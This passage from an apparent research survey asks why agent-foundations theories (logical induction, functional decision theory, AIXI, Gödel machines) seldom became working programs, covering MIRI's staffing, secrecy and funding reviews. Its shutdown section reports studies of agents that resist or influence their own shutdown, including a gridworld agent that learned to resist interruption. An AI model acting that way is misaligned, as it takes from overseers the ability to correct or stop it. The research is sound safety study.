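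Meulemans and colleagues present this as a way to get, without logical counterfactuals, the cooperation that functional decision theory aims for. It is a form of evidential decision theory, so it inherits the dispute over the smoking lesion. It also has a version of the five-and-ten problem. They prove that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some starting beliefs make the agent stick to that policy, because it treats any departure from it as evidence that it lives in a bad world. An agent with such beliefs could keep taking five dollars instead of ten forever.

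This work is also theoretical and includes no running agent. The ideal agents are uncomputable, and any practical approximation would probably lose the guarantee that the agent's hypotheses include the true world. Meulemans and colleagues liken these agents to current AI models, which can also predict both observations and their own actions. They leave open whether ordinary training can produce predictions close enough to the ideal to keep the benefits.

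### Asking language models

Language models can answer questions about Newcomb's problem even though nobody has programmed a decision theory into them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses two kinds of multiple-choice questions. Attitude questions ask what a model favors, such as whether a player should cooperate with an exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma. Capability questions test reasoning, for example about whether someone should wear a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

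The study reports that telling models how similar they are can lead them to cooperate. It measures the similarity of two models by how often they give the same answer. Models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time.

Such tests measure a model's dispositions. A model that cooperates with its copy might be reasoning as evidential or functional decision theory recommends, or repeating an argument that was common in its training text, and its answer would be the same in each case. Another question describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and waking up late, and asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks. This has the structure of the smoking lesion, but a model could correctly answer "no" and still recommend getting up early, as an evidential decision theorist would. A more informative test would give a model new problems with real payoffs, and vary only whether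 the other party's behavior comes from a prediction of the model's decision or from a shared cause.

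## What blocked implementation: cost, missing definitions, missing tests or missing people?

The attempts to implement these theories stopped for different reasons, and three questions help tell the reasons apart. Would a million times more computing power have helped? Would a competent programmer have known what to write? Could anyone have told whether the program worked?

| Case | A million times more computing power | Knowing what to write | Telling whether it worked |
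|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction algorithm | Would add about three sentences | Yes, apart from the order of the traders | Only for separate parts, such as the price search |
| FairBot with an exhaustive proof search | Would add about four characters to the proofs it can find | Yes, once someone chooses a proof system | Partly: defecting against its copy could mean a bug or too low a limit |
| Programs in the 2013 tournament | Would not end a loop of mutual simulation | Yes | Yes, from the scores |
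| Kumar and Fallenstein's self-modifying robot | Would speed up the handling of long proofs | Mostly | Yes, from the proof checker |
| A robot that learns to win the Precommitment game | Would not help AIXItl | No | Yes, from the cargo it brings home |
| Functional decision theory for any problem | Would hardly help | No, because the theory has no rule for drawing the arrows | Only where people agree on the right choice |
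| Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's bidding agent | Unnecessary for a small set of hypotheses | Yes | Yes, from its rewards |
| ARC's estimates for random networks | Unnecessary | Yes, for this narrow task | Yes, by comparison with sampling |

Faster computers would have helped the two programs with the largest searches very little. Each extra sentence multiplies the work of Flint's logical induction program by up to 44, so a million times more computing power would take it from ten sentences to about thirteen. Each extra character multiplies the work of FairBot's search by 30, so the same increase would add about four characters. Only a different method would let them go much further, as merge sort does for sorting.

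Finding a different method usually involves trial and error. A programmer tries a shortcut, measures how much it reduces accuracy and keeps it if the reduction is small. ARC could do this because anyone can run a network many times and compare its average output with the estimate. Someone who speeds up logical induction has nothing similar to measure, so the algorithm may have stayed slow partly because nobody had a test to guide improvements.

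Faster computers would help functional decision theory even less. Going from six observed bits to seven raises the number of policies to search from 2^64 to 2^128. A million is about 2^20, so a computer a million times faster couldn't handle even one extra bit. The search also can't start until someone decides which parts of the world depend on the agent's decision.

Levine divides the making of an AI system into five stages: defining the desired behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deployment. In one of Levine's examples, a tool for proving inequalities, the definition is that the tool should either produce a checkable proof or answer "unknown". The measure is the share of benchmark statements it proves within fixed limits on time and proof length. Functional decision theory has no definition this usable. Logical induction has an exact definition, but no measure that applies to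 a finite run. A good measure isn't enough either. The Precommitment game has a clear score, but nobody knew how to build a robot that could learn to win it.

A programmer could give the bidding agent a small set of hypotheses, run it cheaply and compare its rewards with those of a standard learning algorithm. Even a poor result would be worth knowing, but nobody appears to have published such a test. Cost, missing definitions and missing tests don't explain this, so the reason may be that too few people had the time or the wish to try.

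### A small team that wrote proofs

Most of these theories came from MIRI or people who had worked with it, and its research staff was tiny. In 2016 MIRI assigned half of its team, three people, to the machine-learning agenda, which left about three for agent foundations. Kumar estimated that the Botworld robot needed four more person-years of work, which would have taken all three of them well over a year.

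The machine-learning agenda might have led to more programs. MIRI chose its eight topics partly because they looked tractable with the machine learning of the time. One was training a system to detect ambiguous cases and notify people of them, which researchers could have tried on existing systems. But MIRI later gave the agenda a lower priority, and the people working on it left, including LaVictoire and Critch, who had both worked on modal agents.

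MIRI mainly wanted people who could prove theorems and explain them. Its priority in 2016 was to hire researchers who could write well and quickly, and Soares named technical writing as one of its main bottlenecks in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*. MIRI did not list programmers who could turn a finished theory into software among its needs.

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), Soares scored each research area from 1 to 5 according to its largest technical result of the year. The category covering logical uncertainty and a related topic got a 5 for 2016, the year of the logical induction paper, which came without a program. Decision theory got a 3. None of the five categories was for implementation, so a program that tested an existing theory would presumably have counted as progress only if it led to a new technical result.

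The research was also moving away from theories that a computer could evaluate. According to the same update, MIRI's decision theorists had replaced provability with probability and fixed points in some places, because these methods had produced most of the recent progress on how an agent can trust a smarter successor. This meant working with logical inductors and reflective oracles, which have no fast evaluator like the one for modal agents. The change was an advance by MIRI's own standards, but it made prototypes less likely.

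MIRI's own view of progress explains the shortage of programs better than any preference in academic publishing for theorems over programs. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) complained that there was no known AI venue for papers whose main point was that the authors had been confused about something and were now a little less confused. Such results often seem obvious once stated, so they are hard to present as practical achievements. A working demonstration would probably have been easier to publish.

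Few people outside MIRI were likely to implement its theory. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), a survey for donors, described MIRI's work as mathematics that academics were unlikely to produce. Academics who would not have developed the theory themselves also had little reason to implement it.

### Programmers for a different project

From 2017 on, MIRI had more money and wanted programmers. Its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would arrive sooner than they had previously expected. MIRI began exploratory research that it didn't plan to publish, and advertised for software engineers to prototype and test safety ideas "related to machine learning". MIRI (2017) presented the new directions as an addition to agent foundations, which would continue.

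According to MIRI's review of that year, the new projects relied much more on hands-on programming. MIRI also recruited Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. But hiring was slow. MIRI aimed to add ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, and had added two by its 2018 fundraiser. Its spending still grew, from a budget of $1.75 million in 2016 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, part of which went to relocating staff during the pandemic.

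Soares explained in a 2018 post why MIRI wanted programmers. It was looking for a new basis for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks through many small adjustments. Its staff would build software to test their intuitions, then quickly revise and retest it. Previously, Soares wrote, the only way MIRI knew to speed up its research was to add a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician".

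MIRI still recruited mathematicians for different work than programmers. Soares recommended its summer fellowship more to mathematicians interested in agent foundations than to computer scientists interested in the new directions. So when the institute could afford programmers, it wanted them for work other than turning logical induction or modal agents into useful software. In the same post, Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers don't use logical induction or functional decision theory and are "not supposed to".

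Some of the new software may have drawn on the older theories, which Soares considered closely connected to the new work. Outsiders can't check, because MIRI decided to keep most of its results private by default. Soares argued that explaining half-finished ideas would take time and help few people, and that some ideas might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Researchers also reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

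Soares expected the secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from other scientists and more difficulty judging potential recruits. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) judged that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback loops of public research. This is one researcher's impression, and some at MIRI disagreed, but secrecy certainly makes the public record of implementations from these years less complete.

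Results could also go unwritten at that time. Soares mentioned stumbling on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is about when an agent can trust the successors it builds. Soares said the paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", because writing papers was getting little of Soares's time. In 2024, Demski still described the search for such results as a main research programme.

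### What the engineering project can tell us

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares's conclusion that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to different experiments.

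MIRI now had money, engineers and software it could run, but its leaders didn't get the results they wanted and couldn't identify the cause. This suggests that agent foundations needed more than a few good programmers. But replacing gradient descent is far more ambitious than writing a faster version of a published algorithm, so a team that failed at the first might have managed the second.

The lack of a suitable test may also have hurt the project. Soares had promised recruits clear feedback, such as whether their code passed a type check or whether they had a proof. A type check automatically tests whether the parts of a program fit together, but passing it doesn't show that a new kind of optimisation would be easier to align. Soares acknowledged that the evidence for progress came mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

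Time pressure was another difficulty. MIRI attributed part of its loss of hope to the feeling that it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Four person-years for one robot is a lot for a small group that thinks it may have only a few years, though it would be modest in a field with decades to spare.

### After the agent foundations team left

MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021, although its agent foundations research continued after 2020. The institute made a larger change when it decided that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

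At the end of June 2024, MIRI's agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but MIRI said they had become increasingly pessimistic that its work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both.

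After the departures, some of the people who knew the theories best were looking for income. Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the team's closure, then applied for grants and jobs and set up a donation page. A reader pointed out that a year's pay would require hundreds of supporters at the highest donation level then offered. The discussions and the search for money left less time for research, let alone for writing software that might have tested it.

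The work is now spread across several groups, and no single organisation has taken over MIRI's former role. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit, reported that research on infra-Bayesianism was continuing but would separate from ALTER. It hoped that ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, would support mathematical work on AI. Aryal and colleagues produced the first running infra-Bayesian agent in 2026. ARC continues to work on heuristic estimators. Much of the recent progress on programs that read each other's code comes from Zürich, where Duclaux and colleagues are mainly based at ETH Zürich and EuroSafeAI. To recruit more people, Levine ends each section of a survey with an open problem for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety.

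### What cheap AI labour has changed

If a shortage of labour was the main obstacle, implementations should become much more common now that AI systems can write code and long proofs with little human labour. For example, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Gauss started from a detailed plan that people had prepared for the 8-dimensional case, and from the original paper for the 24-dimensional case. In another project, a single mathematician took ten days to guide an AI system through formalising a result in mathematical physics.

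The paper on logical induction also has complete definitions and detailed proofs, so AI systems could probably formalise it in much the same way. Nobody appears to have published such a formalisation, or a program that goes well beyond Flint's. Work on the Botworld robot, where labour was most clearly the obstacle, doesn't appear to have resumed either.

Researchers have done more work on modal agents. Besides checking known results, Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question about a match between two proof-searching programs, DUPOC and CUPOD. They describe their library as the first computer-checked treatment of such programs when their resources are limited. But the library doesn't run the programs' searches, and nobody appears to have tried Levine's experiment with a limited search, even though the experiment is small, well defined and easy to check.

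Cheap AI labour has produced far more proofs about agents than working agents, partly because proofs are easier to check. When an AI system writes a proof in Lean, the checker accepts or rejects it, and the system can keep trying without a person judging each attempt. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that the same feedback could help train future AI provers. If an AI system writes a faster logical inductor, no such checker accepts or rejects the inductor's prices. It could also propose a hundred definitions of a logical counterfactual, but researchers would still need a way to choose between them.

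The lack of attempts is weak evidence for any particular explanation, because AI systems have only recently become able to do this work, few people know the theories, and some programs may exist unpublished. It also doesn't show that an attempt would fail. Some researchers, such as Altair, don't want prototypes and wouldn't want them even if programmers cost less.

The bidding agent and Levine's experiment are the best cases to watch, because both have clear instructions and a result anyone could check, and an AI system could write most of the code. If they are still undone in a year or two, lack of interest will be a better explanation than lack of labour.

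## Which other theories of ideal agents became working programs, and what did they give up?

AIXI is in one way less practical than logical induction, because no computer can run it. But by 2009 researchers had built a program based on it that learned simple games. They had to give up parts of the theory, as did the people who built programs from other theories of ideal agents. How well such a program tests a theory depends on which parts the researchers kept.

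### From AIXI to simple games

AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted average over every program that could have produced the data so far. A program of n bits has weight 2^(−n), so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a program that generates an endless film to show how fast Solomonoff induction learns. If the shortest version of the program has N bits, Solomonoff induction makes at most N wrong predictions in total. Each time it predicts a bit wrongly, the programs that made the same mistake hold at least half of the remaining weight, and they drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the correct program's 2^(−N), so it can halve at most N times.

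AIXI adds planning by considering every action it could take and every possible response, a fixed number of steps ahead. Even AIXItl, the bounded version, needs far too much computation to run. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) replaced both the prediction and the planning with extended versions of existing, faster algorithms.

For prediction, they replaced programs with trees that give a probability for the next bit based on the last few. One tree might give a 90% chance of a 0 after a 1, and even odds after a 0. There are 458,330 such trees that look back at most five bits, and the number grows very rapidly with each additional bit. But context tree weighting, a method from data compression, can calculate the exact weighted average of all their predictions in time proportional to the number of bits they look back. Like Solomonoff induction, it gives simpler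 hypotheses more weight.

Veness and colleagues' agent plans by sampling possible futures, mostly the promising ones. In a maze with 4 actions and 16 possible observations, an exact search eight steps ahead would have to consider 64^8 (about 280 trillion) sequences. The agent needed about 500 samples per move.

They also gave up AIXI's way of exploring. AIXI tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to gain it more reward than the action loses, but an agent that plans only a few steps ahead often can't account for that gain. During training, their agent therefore started by choosing actions at random at least 90% of the time, then gradually did so less often.

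The agent started each game without knowing the rules. On eight small games, it came close to the best possible play.

| Game | What makes it difficult | Turns of experience | Search time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | Every position looks the same | 5,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Cheese maze | Some positions look alike | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | Listening for the tiger gives the wrong door 15% of the time | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
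| Extended tiger | The agent can listen only while sitting and open doors only while standing | 50,000 | 12.6 seconds |
| 4 × 4 grid | Every position looks the same | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe | The agent has to discover which moves are legal | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Rock-paper-scissors | The opponent has a slight bias to discover | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | The opponent's card is hidden and its strategy is optimal | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

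It matched or beat two rival learning algorithms on these games, most of which came from other researchers' papers. So it is a working prototype, though the problems were very small and Veness and colleagues chose its settings separately for each game.

They also tried a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. The agent based its predictions on only about the last 96 bits of its history, which is fewer than four turns at 26 bits per turn.

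*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on the same work, states that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". This is true in the sense that one program learned all these games. But Solomonoff induction would also soon learn a sequence of bits that has a 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else, because a very short program can generate it. A tree that looks back 96 bits can't learn this sequence, because the gaps between the 1s eventually become longer than 96 bits. Veness and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could not handle real images or sound.

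Still, it is clear what each part of their program approximates, and a weaker form of AIXI's guarantee also holds. If one of the trees describes the environment well, the agent's total prediction error stays below a limit that depends on that tree's weight.

### Neural networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues based a program on Solomonoff's theory in a different way, by training neural networks to predict the output of randomly chosen programs, with limits on each program's length, running time and output. A particular 10-bit program comes up about once in 1,000 random draws and a particular 20-bit program once in a million, so the training data favors simple explanations. Purely random programs rarely do anything interesting, so the researchers also used a sampling method that produced 137 times as many interesting ones.

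Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on this data could transfer their learning to other tasks. In a separate experiment, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by trees like those in Veness and colleagues' agent. The largest networks matched context tree weighting, which gives the best possible predictions for such data. The experiment with random programs had no such standard for comparison. The proof that training approaches Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent and learn the right answer, assumptions that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

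*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates what happens when a network only comes close to the ideal predictor. Suppose one training sequence in a million starts with a certain opening, after which the network guesses the next 10,000 bits at random. This adds at most 0.01 bits to its average training loss, so training does almost nothing to correct the guessing. But in an environment that always starts with that opening, the network guesses all 10,000 bits at random, while the ideal predictor would make at most about 20 mistakes if the environment has a weight of about one in a million.

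The extra error stays small when averaged over all environments in proportion to their weights. The approximation therefore keeps the theory's good average performance but can lose the guarantee for each individual environment that made Solomonoff induction universal. Li and Teng's results suggest that including more examples of rare but important tasks in the training data could partly remedy this.

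No program could keep the full guarantee. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces this limit to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's criticism of an earlier theory of prediction. For any program that predicts bits, one can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The first program then gets every bit of a computable sequence wrong. The same chapter notes that Solomonoff's theory has become popular again as a possible way to explain deep learning. Researchers don't have to run the theory for this, because they use it to understand programs that already exist.

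### The Gödel machine without the proofs

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. According to *Gödel Machines*, it can rewrite any part of its own code once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007) explains that its initial software includes axioms describing the hardware, the software itself, whatever is known about the environment, and the goal. A proof searcher goes through pairs, each consisting of a proof and a new program, until it finds a proof that switching to the new program increases expected achievement of the goal. The machine can also replace the searcher this way.

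No useful version of the Gödel machine ran. One reason is that searching for proofs takes too much computation, which also stopped FairBot. A harder problem is that for most practical changes, nobody can write down axioms that imply the benefit. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to an AI system that writes code, which may help or confuse the system depending on the task and how its language model was trained. Kumar and Fallenstein's self-verifying robot had trouble even in Botworld, where the rules were completely known. Better AI provers would speed up the search, but they can't prove a benefit that doesn't follow from the axioms.

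Zhang and colleagues replaced proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. The system repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and adds it to its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

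They ran 80 rounds of this on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, on the tasks used during the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after switching the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
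| SWE-bench, after switching the model to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark is probably lower because the search picked the winner partly for doing well on the smaller set. The gains are still large, and they mostly carry over to other models and tasks. Versions without self-modification or without the archive did worse. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

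The changes were sensible programming work, such as a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing the whole file and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The system couldn't change the language model inside its agents or the procedure for choosing agents from the archive.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is hard to call an implementation of Schmidhuber's theory. A Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that the change will be beneficial, while the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored lower than their parents. The program keeps the name and the aim of a system that improves itself by rewriting its own code, but none of the theory's guarantees, even in a weaker form. Zhang and colleagues warn that selecting only for benchmark scores could introduce vulnerabilities or unwanted behavior, although they found no harmful behavior in their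 agents. Milawa, a theorem prover, is closer to the original idea because it replaces its proof checker only after a proof that the new checker is as trustworthy as the old one, though the proof doesn't show that the new checker is more useful.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) is more generous, describing a feasible Gödel machine as elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived. These agents made self-rewriting practical, but not the proofs. The same paper describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself, restoring a part of the original design that the 2025 system had left out. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), moves closer to the theory in another way. It guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants, much as a Gödel machine would value a rewrite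 for everything that follows from it.

### Agents that don't mind when they are shut down

One result from alignment theory was implemented in trained agents. Soares, Fallenstein and two co-authors posed the shutdown problem in 2015. An agent with almost any goal can usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, so it has a reason to stop people switching it off. Several theorems show that agents meeting a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. These theorems all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

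The philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal drops this assumption. The agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, it may prefer a long run with three coins to a long run with one, but have no preference between either of these and a short run with two. This can't be ordinary indifference, because if the short run were as good as each long run, the two long runs would have to be equally good. Thornley defines preferences by behavior, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

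Thornley, Roman and colleagues (*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, 2024) trained simple agents to behave this way while collecting coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents trained with ordinary rewards learn to press the button almost every time.

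The new reward depends on the agent's earlier choices. The agent plays the same grid 64 times in a row, and the reward for a coin is

0.9^(a − b) × (value of the coin ÷ most the agent could have collected in a run of that length).

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and b is what a would be if the agent had divided its choices evenly. After eight long runs and two short ones, b is 5, so the reward for another long run is multiplied by 0.9^3, or about 0.73, and the reward for a short run by 0.9^(−3), or about 1.37. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to pick a length at random with equal probability, then collect as much as possible in that time.

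The trained agents pressed the button about half the time. They learned about as quickly as agents with ordinary rewards and collected 90% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents. But each of these agents learned only a single grid and stored what it learned in a table.

In a follow-up, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 unseen ones. With two standard training methods, agents with the new reward collected 74% of the available value, while ordinary agents collected 67% and 64%. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids. Agents with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and ordinary agents scored 0, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means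 dividing choices evenly.

The first results with a language model were less reliable, because they depended partly on the order of the answer options. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, updated in October 2026, reports new experiments on four larger models, with the options in random order. After training, these models' neutrality was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained with an ordinary reward.

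Another test checked whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when they were shut down. In one example, a model is writing a legal brief that will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, with a 65% chance of early shutdown. Writing a script would cut this chance to 25%, but the time spent on it would lower the two scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary agent would write it. Thornley's ideal agent would decline, because the script makes the brief worse whether shutdown comes early or late. Compared with ordinary training, the new training lowered the share of answers that accepted such trades by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain from the influence.

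The models had never trained on such gambles, so this is evidence that training agents to choose randomly can lead them to accept shutdown in other situations. But the theory requires that an agent never give anything up to resist shutdown, and its proof applies only to agents that meet its conditions exactly. These tests are also much simpler than the situations in which a capable agent might resist shutdown.

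Researchers also disagree about how much performance such training sacrifices. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that solutions to the shutdown problem sacrifice a lot, while Thornley and colleagues found a small loss. But Thornley and colleagues compare an agent only with the best it could have done in the length of run it chose. An agent that collects the 2-point coin half the time and the 3-point coin the other half gets a perfect score, yet averages 2.5 points when it could have had 3. Thornley expects this loss to matter less outside the grids, where agents can rarely choose exactly how long they will run and would act as if they had no influence over it. Experiments in larger environments would help settle this.

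Researchers soon used the proposal to train agents, partly because it concerns behavior that is easy to measure. The reward can be based directly on a count of how often an agent chooses a long run.

### Boosting, and the theories nobody remembers

In learning theory, a proof led to a widely used program with little loss. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learning method only slightly better than guessing can always be turned into a very accurate one. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can. His construction trains three weak predictors, the second and third on examples chosen to expose earlier mistakes, and takes a majority vote. If each predictor is wrong 40% of the time on its own examples, the vote is wrong at most 35.2% of the time. Repeating the construction reduces the error further.

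Schapire and two colleagues tried this on handwritten digits within about three years. In 1995, Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost, which trains predictors one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. It was much easier to use than the earlier method, partly because it didn't need to know in advance how good the weak predictors would be. It also kept a guarantee on training error. If each predictor is wrong on 40% of the weighted examples, about 226 rounds are enough to bring the error on the training examples below 1%.

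Schapire's proof led to a practical algorithm in five years, compared with 45 years from Solomonoff's 1964 papers to Veness and colleagues' agent. Schapire had several advantages. His original construction already ran in a reasonable time, researchers could use any set of labelled examples to test whether a new version was better, and his guarantee applied to a finite number of rounds.

This section covers only theories that became programs, so its cases can't show how often that happens. Researchers seldom write histories of theories that led nowhere, and a theory such as the Gödel machine may stay well known partly because later projects adopt its name. A fair comparison would track every theory of learning or decision-making published in, say, 1990, but nobody appears to have done this.

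Proposed solutions to the shutdown problem are a small sample that includes some of the failures. Cullen and colleagues list eight kinds, including Thornley's, and count three with experimental support. One of the other five is Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's theory of which learning algorithms can be interrupted without learning to avoid interruption. In DeepMind's gridworlds, however, an agent of a type the theory predicted would be safe accepted interruption, while one of another type learned to resist. The list is also incomplete, because it includes only proposals that somebody still thought worth citing.

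## Does the gap show that the theory is irrelevant, immature or aimed at something else?

A theory with no prototype after ten years may be useless, or it may need more time, since some theories take decades to lead to a program. It may also have a purpose that a prototype wouldn't serve.

If agent foundations is irrelevant, developers will build useful systems without it, and its concepts will describe those systems badly. If it is immature, partial implementations will improve and researchers will overcome the known obstacles one by one. If it aims to understand agents rather than build them, the test is whether it has given people concepts and warnings they would otherwise have lacked. The answer need not be the same for every result, since some, such as logical induction, are fully defined and others are not.

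### A funder's doubts

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, spent months of effort deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI chose five of its recent results for assessment. The reviewers were four technical advisers (including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

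Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). They compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI received $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year that would have paid for four to six more researchers.

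Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the advisers' reasons. One of the papers, by Fallenstein and Kumar, is about a system that can trust its successor's proofs. One adviser thought developers would probably train systems to reason well and then test how reliable they were. Another expected AI systems to use logic when it was useful but not to reason mainly by proving theorems, so Löb's theorem would rarely limit them. Both expectations describe today's strongest systems well.

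In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) accepted much of this. He wrote that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for describing what a program will do. But he didn't think using rules of thumb would remove the difficulties. A rule of thumb probably won't work well if the ideal it approximates doesn't work. For example, Putnam's trick of doing the opposite of each prediction defeats a neural network as surely as it defeats a search for proofs.

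Soares thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a system smarter than people without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He also thought basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI arrived first. So far the evidence is against this, since MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent failed and developers kept training neural networks.

The 2016 review was an imperfect test of the theory. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection of papers favored newer staff, and no outside academic reviewed logical induction because it was still unpublished. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, their reaction was weak evidence about its progress, but outsiders also had no obvious way to judge that progress.

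A year later, an outside machine-learning researcher with a strong reputation gave logical induction a very positive review. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), this review contributed to a new grant of $3.75 million over three years. The funder was still sceptical of most of the advisers' arguments, but it had become more confident that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

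### Putting a number on irrelevance

In the same year, Dewey published his own estimates. He saw about a 25% chance that a description of agents from this kind of research would apply to advanced AI. He also considered it bad news that few AI researchers supported the work. Overall, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if there were little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance given the other research he expected.

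His main argument was that he had found no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design the system or fix a fault in it. Solomonoff induction and AIXI were the obvious candidates, and he didn't think either had been applicable to real systems. Veness and colleagues' agent is a partial exception, but it learned only very small games.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already had, such as favoring simple explanations and searching through possible futures. He thought Bayesian probability was a better precedent, since researchers use it to justify and choose methods in machine learning. A good theory of logical uncertainty might become useful in the same way. The Bayesian example shows that an abstract theory can help practitioners who never carry out its ideal calculations, but not how often that happens.

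Soares also wanted theory early because some small design decisions are hard to reverse. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that lose track of where a text ends can write over other parts of memory, and attackers were still exploiting this decades later. Soares expected similar mistakes in AI design to make AI very hard to align, though he thought the most likely result of a serious flaw was a system that didn't work.

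Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with people in unfamiliar situations. A very harmful decision would then require a series of steps that people had endorsed. He also expected many mistakes to show up in weaker systems first, while they could still be corrected. Developers have since trained language models on human text and human feedback, which is closer to Dewey's proposal than to anything in agent foundations. Their success in making capable systems doesn't show whether this kind of training will keep much more capable ones aligned.

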